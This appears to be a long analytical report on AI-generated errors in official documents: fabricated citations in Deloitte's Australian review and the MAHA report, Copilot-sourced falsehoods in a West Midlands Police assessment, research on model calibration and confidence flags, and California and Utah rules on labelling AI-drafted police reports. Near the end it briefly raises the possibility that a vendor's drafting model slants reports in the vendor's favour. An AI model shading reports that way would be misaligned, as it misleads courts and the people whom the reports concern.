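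A model asked to complete a citation may make up the missing details. The report attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five pages. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, so a model may have turned an incomplete reference into a plausible book.

Before publication, the department had a chance to question whether the cited works existed. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with the footnotes and references, but nine were broken links and the other three were about page numbers.

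A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*, who contacted the department on 22 August. The journalist's query appears in correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released separately. The journalist asked about both Crawford books, an article that could not be found, and a real article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had cited Carney to support a point about modular software design, but according to the journalist, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

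Five days later the journalist asked about *Amato*. Deloitte's report quoted "Justice Davis" as writing that a person's entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". The judge's name was Davies, and no such passage appears in the court's orders. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26, which don't exist. It also attributed a genuine quotation to the wrong paragraph, and in three places gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

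Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this in a letter dated 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised but had never mentioned generative AI as the cause. She asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, a little over a fifth of the fee, and Deloitte repaid it.

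The employment department also checked each reference and marked it "Accurate" or "Review required". This turned up many smaller mistakes, such as two accounting scholars whose first names had been swapped and a parliamentary report credited to the wrong committee. The notes cover whether each source exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The Carney article could therefore have passed this check once someone had fixed the title.

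Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, after a review directed by its chief risk officer. It had fixed the citations, rewritten the summary of *Amato* and added a disclosure about AI. As Deloitte described it to the department, the disclosure covered the agreed use of a model to analyse code, but not the use of models on the citations and the case summary, which had caused the errors. The department published the new version on 3 October and replaced it on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

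Deloitte and the department both said that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. This is plausible for findings that came from the code, interviews and internal documents. A critic quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* concluded that if a claim can stay the same while its sources change, it was probably never based on any particular source. Both could be right about different parts of the report, but a reader of the original could not tell which claims depended on their footnotes.

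According to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an *Australian Financial Review* article, the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, and the Department of Finance wrote to ask every federal agency that had used Deloitte in the past year about the quality of the firm's work. By then similar errors had come to light in a Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador (Fortune, 2025).

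### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on chronic illness in children, with more than 500 citations. The report was meant to provide the evidence for new policies, and the commission planned to publish a strategy in August. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS looked up the citations and contacted researchers named in them. Their article, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, identified seven cited sources that did not appear to exist.

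One cited study, on adolescent anxiety, was credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes. The citation gave a journal, volume, issue number and link, but the link didn't work and the issue contained no such study. Keyes had done research on the subject but said the paper was not real. Harold Farber, a lung specialist, also denied writing a study on the overprescription of steroids for children with asthma.

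There is strong evidence that a model was involved in some of the references. *The Washington Post* found web addresses containing a marker that OpenAI's tools leave behind (republished in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*). At least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* (2025), did not confirm at the time that anyone had used AI. Without drafts or an account like Deloitte's, outsiders can't tell who used a chatbot, for which passages, or whether anyone reviewed the results.

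The report also misrepresented real studies. It cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo. It used a study of college students to support a claim about children's sleep. These errors could have come from a model or from a person who read only the abstract.

Officials changed or replaced at least 18 citations after the story appeared, including all seven that didn't exist. According to NOTUS, some of the replacements were wrong too. The new source for the claim about therapy was a review by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who said it covered only adults. For the asthma claim, officials replaced the invented study with a real one by Farber, but it covered a single insurance programme in Texas, using data from 2011 to 2015. Farber had already told NOTUS that generalising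 from it to the whole country would take "a tremendous leap of faith".

Officials seem to have kept the claims and looked for papers to fit them. The citations then led to real papers, which made the remaining errors harder to spot. The White House also stopped marking its changes and deleted its notes of earlier ones, so a reader who had relied on the first version couldn't see what had changed without finding an archived copy.

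### The West Midlands Police assessment

The invented football match was the most obvious error in the report that West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group on 24 October 2025. Cooke listed seven more inaccuracies, mostly about disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi Tel Aviv played there in 2024. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The West Midlands report also described "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers", but the official Dutch reports mention a single assault on a driver.

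Cooke traced only the claim about the match to Microsoft Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but it did not publish which ones. It found that some of the questionable information in a police letter of 10 October, which mentioned people being thrown into the river, came from an AI search. The force's use of Copilot was unauthorised.

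Police sent that letter before the group first advised a ban, on 16 October, so unlike the invented match, it could have affected the decision. Police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing that day, but Cooke thought the commanders who recommended the ban would have had them in mind. How much difference the inaccuracies made is uncertain, because the force also expected large protests and had intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves.

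Cooke attributed the distorted picture to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. This helps explain why nobody caught the errors, even though the force had reviewed official Dutch reports that contradicted the claim about the river. Officers expected to find evidence of violent fans, and the search tool returned a vivid account of them.

The force repeated the report's errors to the public. One officer told inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the report. The match in Birmingham went ahead on 6 November without the away fans. Besides the staff member, the IOPC is investigating three serving officers and the former chief constable, who it says may have failed to scrutinise the report properly.

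### Audit files

Investors and lenders rely on an auditor's signed opinion that a company's accounts are sound, but they never see the working papers behind it. Regulators inspect those papers, including the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in Britain and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States. Their documentation standards, ISA (UK) 230 and AS 1215, set almost the same test. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to tell from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The team can explain its papers in person, but it can't use an explanation to replace missing ones.

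Suppose an auditor gives a model 80 leases, asks it to list any unusual terms, and files only its answer. A later reviewer can't tell which leases the model received, what the auditor asked for, or whether anyone checked the answer against the leases. Repeating the request may produce a different answer, especially if the vendor has changed the model since. If the model missed a costly clause, the reviewer couldn't tell from the answer alone. To meet the standard, the auditor would probably need to keep a list of the leases, the request, the unedited answer, the name and version of the tool, and a note of which leases someone read and what they found.

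In June 2025 the FRC published guidance on AI in audits, with a worked example and advice on documentation. In a review published with the guidance, the FRC found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. The PCAOB has amended its standards on analysing data with software, and the changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The amendments don't create a separate test for text written by a language model, so the ordinary documentation standard applies.

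Deloitte's Australian report was an assurance review of a computer system, not an audit of accounts, but it shows why an audit trail matters. Deloitte's letter names the tools and the tasks but doesn't include the summary of *Amato* that staff gave the model or the model's output. An outside reader therefore can't tell whether the model invented the quotation or the summary already contained it.

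### Which check would have caught which error

Looking up the sources takes little effort and would have caught the most embarrassing errors. Catching others required someone who read the source closely or who had been present.

| Error | What would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Crawford's nonexistent books | A library catalogue |
| The invented *Amato* quotation | The court's orders, which have no paragraph 25 |
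| Nonexistent health studies | The journals' tables of contents |
| The West Ham match | A fixture list |
| The claim about the river | The Dutch reports that the force already had |
| A review of antidepressants cited on therapy | Reading the review's methods |
| Farber's Texas study cited for the whole country | Reading the study and judging how far it generalises |
| A detail missing from an asylum summary | Reading the whole transcript |
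| A false warning of suicide in a care record | The social worker's memory, or the recording if it survives |

In the three public cases, people outside the organisation found the problems. An academic noticed problems with the references on welfare law, reporters asked scientists about papers attributed to them, and *The Sunday Times* asked Dutch police about events they had handled. They could do this because the reports had been published or leaked. An asylum summary, by contrast, stays inside the Home Office. The applicant knows the facts best, but has no reason to ask for the summary if they don't know it exists.

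## Whether a model should mark how sure it is

In the Home Office's pilot summaries, a date the model guessed would have looked the same as a date an asylum applicant gave. A model could instead mark the sentences that need checking. Whether this would help depends on how accurate the marks are and what readers do with them.

### What a model could mark

A statement's epistemic status is how well supported it is: observed, inferred, quoted, uncertain or unknown. Suppose an applicant says in an interview that police detained his brother, and later mentions that he left town the following week. A model summarizing this in one sentence could mark that sentence in several ways.

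| What the model marks | The sentence in the summary |
|---|---|
| Nothing | He left town because police had detained his brother. |
| Confidence | He left town because police had detained his brother (70% confident). |
| Source | He left town because police had detained his brother (answers 41 and 57). |
| Observed or inferred | He said that police detained his brother and that he left a week later. Inference: he left because of the detention. |
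| What it could not find | Police detained his brother, and he left town a week later. The transcript gives no reason for his leaving. |

A confidence level such as 70% gives the official a reason to check a statement again, but doesn't show what to check for. It is also ambiguous, because it could mean the chance that the applicant said something happened or the chance that it did happen. Only the first is useful in a summary, since it is the official's job to judge whether the applicant is telling the truth.

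With the answer numbers, the official can check the sentence in a minute and see that the applicant never gave a reason. But a model can attach a reference to a passage that doesn't support the sentence. Labelling the inference avoids the error altogether. The official can see from the note about the missing reason what to ask next, much as officers can from the blanks in Axon's draft police reports. Most research has been about confidence levels, probably because numbers are easy to score.

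### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its statements that prove true. If a calibrated model marks 100 statements as 80% certain, about 80 of them should be true.

Suppose a model marks ten statements at 90% confidence and ten at 60%. Eight of the first ten and six of the second ten are true. Expected calibration error, the most common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, groups statements with similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

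Another measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over all the statements. A statement marked 90% adds 0.01 to the total if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and the model in the example scores 0.205.

Now suppose another model writes "70%" beside all 20 statements. Fourteen are true, so its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't use its marks to tell which six are false. The model lacks what *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting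 ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model that always writes 70% scores 0.5, and the one that used two levels scores 0.62.

An editor with time to check only five sentences needs discrimination (confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones) more than calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right). In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUC, a measure of discrimination, mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have had to withhold 52% of its correct ones too. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to give doubtful answers but hedge them.

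### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward guessing. Errors begin when a model first learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. The proof treats writing as harder than judging, in that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid.

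Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage that answer. They typically give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, and even a less likely guess scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing.

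"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points by this formula (the paper prints two). An answer with a 75% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.75 − (0.25 × 3) = 0, the same as "I don't know", so answering raises the expected score only above that level. At 90%, the penalty is nine points. A law firm might want an even higher threshold for case citations, since looking one up takes minutes and filing a false one can bring sanctions.

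According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the systems that score answers during training learn this preference. Developers also use models as graders. In an early test, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), most of these graders marked down answers that expressed doubt, even though the added doubt didn't affect whether the answers were correct.

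Models may still contain usable information about their own errors. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity carries a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation: stated confidence is itself generated text, and the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. A vendor might therefore mark confidence more accurately by computing it from internal signals than by asking the model to state it, but developers of commercial models often don't give customers access to those signals.

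### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The most relevant legal test, from *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), measures whether a model indicates that the right authority is missing. It uses passages from U.S. court opinions that cite a case and then state its holding (what the court in that case decided). The test hides the holding and offers five to choose from. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages.

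In this test, Demir didn't ask the six models how confident they were. If a model is as confident when it chooses a wrong holding as when it chooses the right one, a lawyer who checks only its low-confidence answers will miss many of the errors. Most of the models were cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger systems may do better. But more reasoning may not help, because earlier work that Demir cites found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

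Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their probabilities for "none of these" had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.89. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the passages with no right answer, but it also abstained in 26% of those that had one. Pairing two models worked better than relying on either one to abstain. Alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, this fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Disagreement between models could therefore be used to mark an answer as uncertain, without either model having to report its confidence.

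*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often consumer chatbots were wrong about legal cases while stating high confidence. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. In one case, Meta AI treated a disputed question about whether a 2018 amendment applied retrospectively as settled, and gave its confidence as 10 out of 10. It had missed the recall of an earlier ruling on the point. These figures count confident errors, so they don't show whether the chatbots' lower confidence levels were accurate.

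Outside law, results also vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newer models. An agency therefore can't assume that a new model is well calibrated, and a good score on short questions may not carry over to a 50-page transcript.

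*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to their own answers than to answers presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. Software that asks a model to rate its draft might get more useful confidence ratings by presenting the draft as someone else's, but this needs testing on real documents.

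### What readers do with expressions of doubt

When nothing marks how sure a model is, readers are poor at telling which of its answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers with the models' usual explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Readers' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. A detailed police narrative could plausibly have the same effect.

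In another experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers adjusted their trust accordingly. The researchers then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that hedges only when it should. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the questions did not, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An officer who was at the scene, or an official with the transcript open, is better able to do that.

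Wording strongly affects how much readers rely on an answer. In another early experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), readers relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", the same as after the neutral "I would answer it's". So a mild hedge may have no effect, while a strong one can make readers reject correct answers too. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Matching such phrases to real accuracy is difficult because most correction methods work only on numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calls calibration in words "largely unsolved".

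More precise marks don't necessarily make readers more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a model's answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no marks, and the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

- Readers who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no marks.
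- Readers who saw a score for each step opened the model's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web less often.
- Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no reliable difference.

The shading showed how probable each word was as the next word, not whether the claim was true. The scores for each step may have made readers think someone had already done the checking. Villavicencio and colleagues offer a kinder explanation, that these readers could judge reliability from the scores without looking elsewhere, but they judged no better than people without scores. None of the participants worked in medicine, so professionals checking their own cases might behave differently.

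Marks of uncertainty may work better when they point to something the reader can do. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a system that ranks the doubtful points in an answer, explains each one and suggests how to respond. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently with the system and found the work less demanding. The study is small, but it fits the asylum example, where an answer number is more useful to an official than a confidence score of "70%".

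### An example with 40 statements

Suppose a model drafts a report containing 40 statements, 2 of which are false. It flags 75% of false statements and 10% of true ones as uncertain. On average, it flags 1.5 false statements and 3.8 true ones, or about 5.3 in total. An editor who checks the flagged statements will therefore find errors in only about 28% of them.

Even so, the flags save a lot of work. If the editor checks every flagged statement carefully, they will catch 1.5 of the 2 errors on average. Checking the same number of statements at random would catch about 0.27. About 1.4% of the unflagged statements are false, compared with 5% of the draft as a whole.

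But an average of half an error per report remains among the unflagged statements. If the marker misses each error independently, about 44% of such reports will contain at least one unflagged false statement. An agency that checked only the flagged statements and filed 1,000 of these reports would put about 500 false statements on record.

These assumptions are fairly generous, because the marker's AUC of 0.825 is near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found. On average, a weaker marker that flagged half of the false statements and 20% of the true ones would produce 8.6 flags, only 12% of them on real errors, and would miss one of the two errors. Even the better marker would raise about four false alarms in a report with no errors, so an editor might learn to dismiss its flags.

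Flags also can't reveal an omission, because a missing fact has no sentence to flag. To show what is missing, the model would have to list what it looked for and didn't find.

### Arguments for and against marking

The main argument for marking is that careful checking is scarce, and marks could direct it to the sentences most likely to be wrong. The Home Office had specialists read every summary in its pilot, which would be expensive across the whole asylum system. Some marks can also help later readers, who see less of the source material. If the West Midlands Police report had noted that the West Ham match came from a Copilot search and that no fixture list included it, Birmingham's safety committee would have had reason to ask whether the match took place.

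One objection is that readers ignore hedges that appear everywhere. Attaching "this may be inaccurate" to every sentence would shield a model from criticism but give readers no information. Yona and colleagues agree that uniform hedging is useless, and want each hedge to reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. An agency can also limit the number of flags, but a stricter limit will let more errors through.

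Another objection is that flagging some text leads people to trust the rest too much. The experiment with medical questions gives this some support, since one kind of mark increased agreement with the model and another reduced checking. An agency could require people to check all names, quotations and citations, flagged or not, along with a random sample of everything else. It could also tell editors roughly how many errors the marker misses. These precautions seem sensible, but they take up some of the time the flags were meant to save.

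Marks may also disappear before anyone else sees them, because a signer under pressure wants a clean document and deleting a flag is easier than resolving it. Software could block the export of a draft until the editor has confirmed, corrected or removed each flagged statement, and could store the marked draft in the audit trail. That would preserve a record of the marks, but it couldn't ensure that the editor had looked at the source before clicking "confirm".

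Police forces and law firms probably worry most that opponents will exploit the marks. A defence lawyer could ask an officer why they signed a sentence that the software rated at 60%. If the officer checked the sentence against the recording, they can say so, and a stored note of the check will support them. If they didn't check it, the court has good reason to know. The number could still mislead a jury, because a 60% rating from a poorly calibrated model is weak evidence of whether the sentence is true.

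Confidence levels belong in the working draft, where they help the editor decide what to check. Once the editor has checked a statement, the signer's own knowledge should support it, and the model's percentage adds nothing. The final record should still identify sources, inferences and gaps, because later readers need them too. Careful officers already write "the witness told me" or "I did not see who threw the bottle", and readers don't regard such phrases as a weakness. If an editor can't resolve a doubt, they should remove the statement or say plainly what remains unknown.

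### What developers' rules ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says that Claude models should be "calibrated". A model should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". This standard rules out needless hedging as well as overconfidence. The constitution also says that deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people violate its honesty norms.

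The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution apply less clearly to a draft that someone else will sign. They cover only sincere assertions, meaning claims the model makes in its own voice. A persuasive essay written on request is exempt because the context makes clear that it doesn't express the model's views. A police report in the officer's voice falls between these cases, because the "I" in the text is the officer, but the officer also relies on the draft as an account of the recording. The constitution's separate rule against creating false impressions suggests that the model should at least tell the officer which parts it inferred, though the honesty rules don't require it to mark each statement.

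OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, listed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an earlier version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Users and developers can override most guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. A company that builds a report-writing tool could therefore tell the model not to express uncertainty, and the officer might never know. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also tells models to avoid "excessive qualifications" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. This is compatible with the rule on expressing uncertainty because it concerns contested opinions, not doubtful facts.

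OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update on 18 August 2026, which clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises could matter when an officer's prompt assumes something the recording doesn't show.

These documents describe what developers want, but a model might not behave that way. In Demir's test, for example, models often chose a holding when they should have answered that none was right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a main target of training and evaluation. If they did, agencies could compare models' calibration before buying.

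### Marks on statements and general disclaimers

Chatbots commonly warn that they can make mistakes. In the example with 40 statements, such a warning amounts to flagging all 40. This covers the two errors but doesn't help the editor find them. A more precise disclaimer, such as "about 5% of statements in this draft are false", would be perfectly calibrated but still have an AUC of 0.5, because it applies equally to every statement.

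A disclaimer or a label saying that a model wrote the text can still persuade someone to check a document they would otherwise have trusted. A mark on an individual statement also helps them decide where to start. The warning "this summary may contain errors" leaves the asylum official with 50 pages to reread, but if a statement is marked "inference: see answers 41 and 57", the official can start with those two answers.

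## Labelling model-written text and keeping the first draft

A notice that a model helped write a report can help someone find the report, though it can't show which sentences came from the model. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires a notice at the bottom of each report written with Draft One. When EFF asked police agencies for lists of these reports, the office searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who didn't require a notice, replied that they couldn't produce a list.

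### What each method can show

A provenance label is a statement or embedded signal that a model produced all or part of a document. An audit trail is the stored first draft, source material and edit history that show who or what wrote each part.

| Method | What it can show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the page | The signer or agency says a model contributed | Leaving it out, deleting it, or copying a passage without it |
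| Disclosure to a court | A lawyer or litigant told the judge about using AI | A missing or untrue statement |
| Metadata | Which program made the file, and when | Pasting or retyping the text into another file |
| Watermark in the wording | A particular model probably chose many of the words | Heavy editing, short passages, or a model without a watermark |
| Audit trail | What the model produced and what people changed | Deleted drafts, unsaved inputs, or work in another program |

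Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its text. A digital signature can protect the metadata by revealing later changes to the file. But many officers copy Draft One's text and paste it into another company's records system, and the metadata isn't copied with plain text.

A watermark survives copying and even retyping because it is in the choice of words. In one common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary in half before the model picks each word. It then makes the model slightly more likely to pick from one half. Someone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured half.

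In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favours, with a standard deviation of about 7. Ordinary text would be very unlikely to contain 130 such words by chance. If an officer rewrites half of a passage that contains 130, the remaining 100 words contain about 65 from the favoured half and the new ones about 50, for a total of 115. A department using 115 as its threshold would wrongly flag about one in 50 reports that officers wrote unaided. More careful editing weakens the watermark further.

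### California's SB 524

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 28 votes to 10, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, applies to state and local agencies that employ peace officers. Each agency must have a policy requiring any official report that AI wrote "either fully or partially" to contain:

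- the name of every AI program used, where a reader will readily see it;
- the prominent statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence";
- the physical or electronic signature of the person who prepared the report, verifying that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.

The name and statement can appear on each page or within the body of the text. An agency that chooses the second option could print the notice only once, and copies of the other pages would not include it. The wording is also the same whether the model wrote one sentence or the entire narrative.

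The first draft can show how the official report differs from what the AI wrote. SB 524 defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and the agency must keep this draft for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, the agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least who used AI and which video or audio footage, if any, went into the report. The statute doesn't require the agency to keep the officer's prompts, the intermediate edits or the version of the model.

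No draft except the final report counts as the officer's statement. Suppose a draft says that a suspect refused to give a name, and the officer changes this to say that the suspect didn't answer. The rule appears meant to stop a lawyer from presenting the discarded sentence as the officer's earlier account. The lawyer could still find the draft useful, for example if it showed that the officer had changed nothing else.

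SB 524 covers systems that draft narratives from body-worn or in-car camera recordings, and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into an AI-enhanced narrative. It appears not to cover tools that work only from typed facts, or a general chatbot given a typed sentence and some photographs. In any case, it would not have applied to the immigration agent who asked ChatGPT for a use-of-force report in Chicago, because the agent was a federal employee.

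The law also bars vendors from sharing, selling or otherwise using the information that police give them, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. But vendors may access the processed data to troubleshoot, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system.

SB 524 sets no penalty for breaking these rules and doesn't specify what a court should do about an unlabelled report or a missing draft. It also doesn't give defendants a separate right to see the draft. Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, expect the retention rules to strengthen discovery, the process by which parties obtain evidence from each other. That will depend on defence lawyers knowing that a draft exists, which the notice on the report makes more likely.

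PORAC, a California police association, told KVPR (2025) that it had sought amendments and was pleased that the final version was "significantly narrowed". The section was still in force in August 2026 (Public.Law, *Penal Code section 13663*).

### Utah's law and other states

Utah acted first with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers more documents and tools than California's law but requires agencies to keep much less.

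| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Official police reports | Police reports and other law enforcement records |
| Tools | Systems that draft from camera recordings or dictation | Any generative AI |
| Notice | Set wording and the name of each program | A disclaimer that the record contains AI content |
| Signer's promise | Reviewed the report; its facts are true and correct | Read and reviewed the record for accuracy |
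| First draft | Kept as long as the report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | User and source footage, at a minimum | No requirement |

If a local officer in Utah wrote a report with an ordinary chatbot, it would need a disclaimer. But if the report proved false, the law wouldn't ensure that anyone could see what the chatbot had written. Utah's certification is also easier to give honestly, because an officer can review a report for accuracy and still miss an error.

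The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police agencies to publicly post their AI policies, the tools they used and each tool's safeguard settings. For each setting, such as requiring a minimum amount of human editing or inserting obvious errors on purpose, an agency would have had to say whether it required the setting, didn't use it or let employees turn it off. The bill exempted administrative tools such as spelling checkers. The Senate passed it 28 to 0 in February, but the House sent it back and it failed on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

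"At least two states", California and Utah, have laws on AI in police report writing, according to Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Other states have broader AI laws that may not cover police reports. Texas, for example, requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human, according to Felix and colleagues. Someone who reads an officer's signed report isn't dealing with an AI system in that sense.

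### Why Axon did not keep first drafts

Axon's tool originally didn't store its drafts, so defence lawyers couldn't obtain them. EFF quotes Axon's senior product manager for generative AI as telling a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Another Axon official compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report typed by hand. The comparison has some merit, because early drafts contain mistakes that the writer then fixes, and a lawyer could make a corrected mistake look sinister. But Draft One, unlike a word processor, supplies the facts. EFF argues that Draft One involves two parties, Axon and the officer, and that the text Axon sends should count as a separate record from the report the officer submits.

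The King County prosecutors feared that an officer couldn't prove where a false statement came from. A saved draft would partly address this by showing whether the model wrote the statement and the officer failed to remove it, or the officer added it. A department could also compare many drafts with final reports to see how often officers correct the model and which errors recur.

Axon could already do some of this itself. When police in Frederick, Colorado, had trouble finding their Draft One reports in 2024, an Axon representative first told them that the software had no filter for them. Axon then exported the data, explaining that it internally tracked which reports used Draft One. A June 2025 document (Axon, 2025) also describes a voluntary programme in which a language model assesses the changes between Draft One's text and the final report, and Axon stores the results.

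Outsiders also have reason to want the drafts, which could help show whether the software favours its vendor. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that a vendor may prefer reports that leave out its other police products or show them in a good light. Stanley describes the incentive but doesn't document a case. A label couldn't reveal such a slant, and a single draft probably couldn't either, because any one omission might be innocent. Finding it would require comparing many drafts with their recordings.

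### What has changed in Draft One

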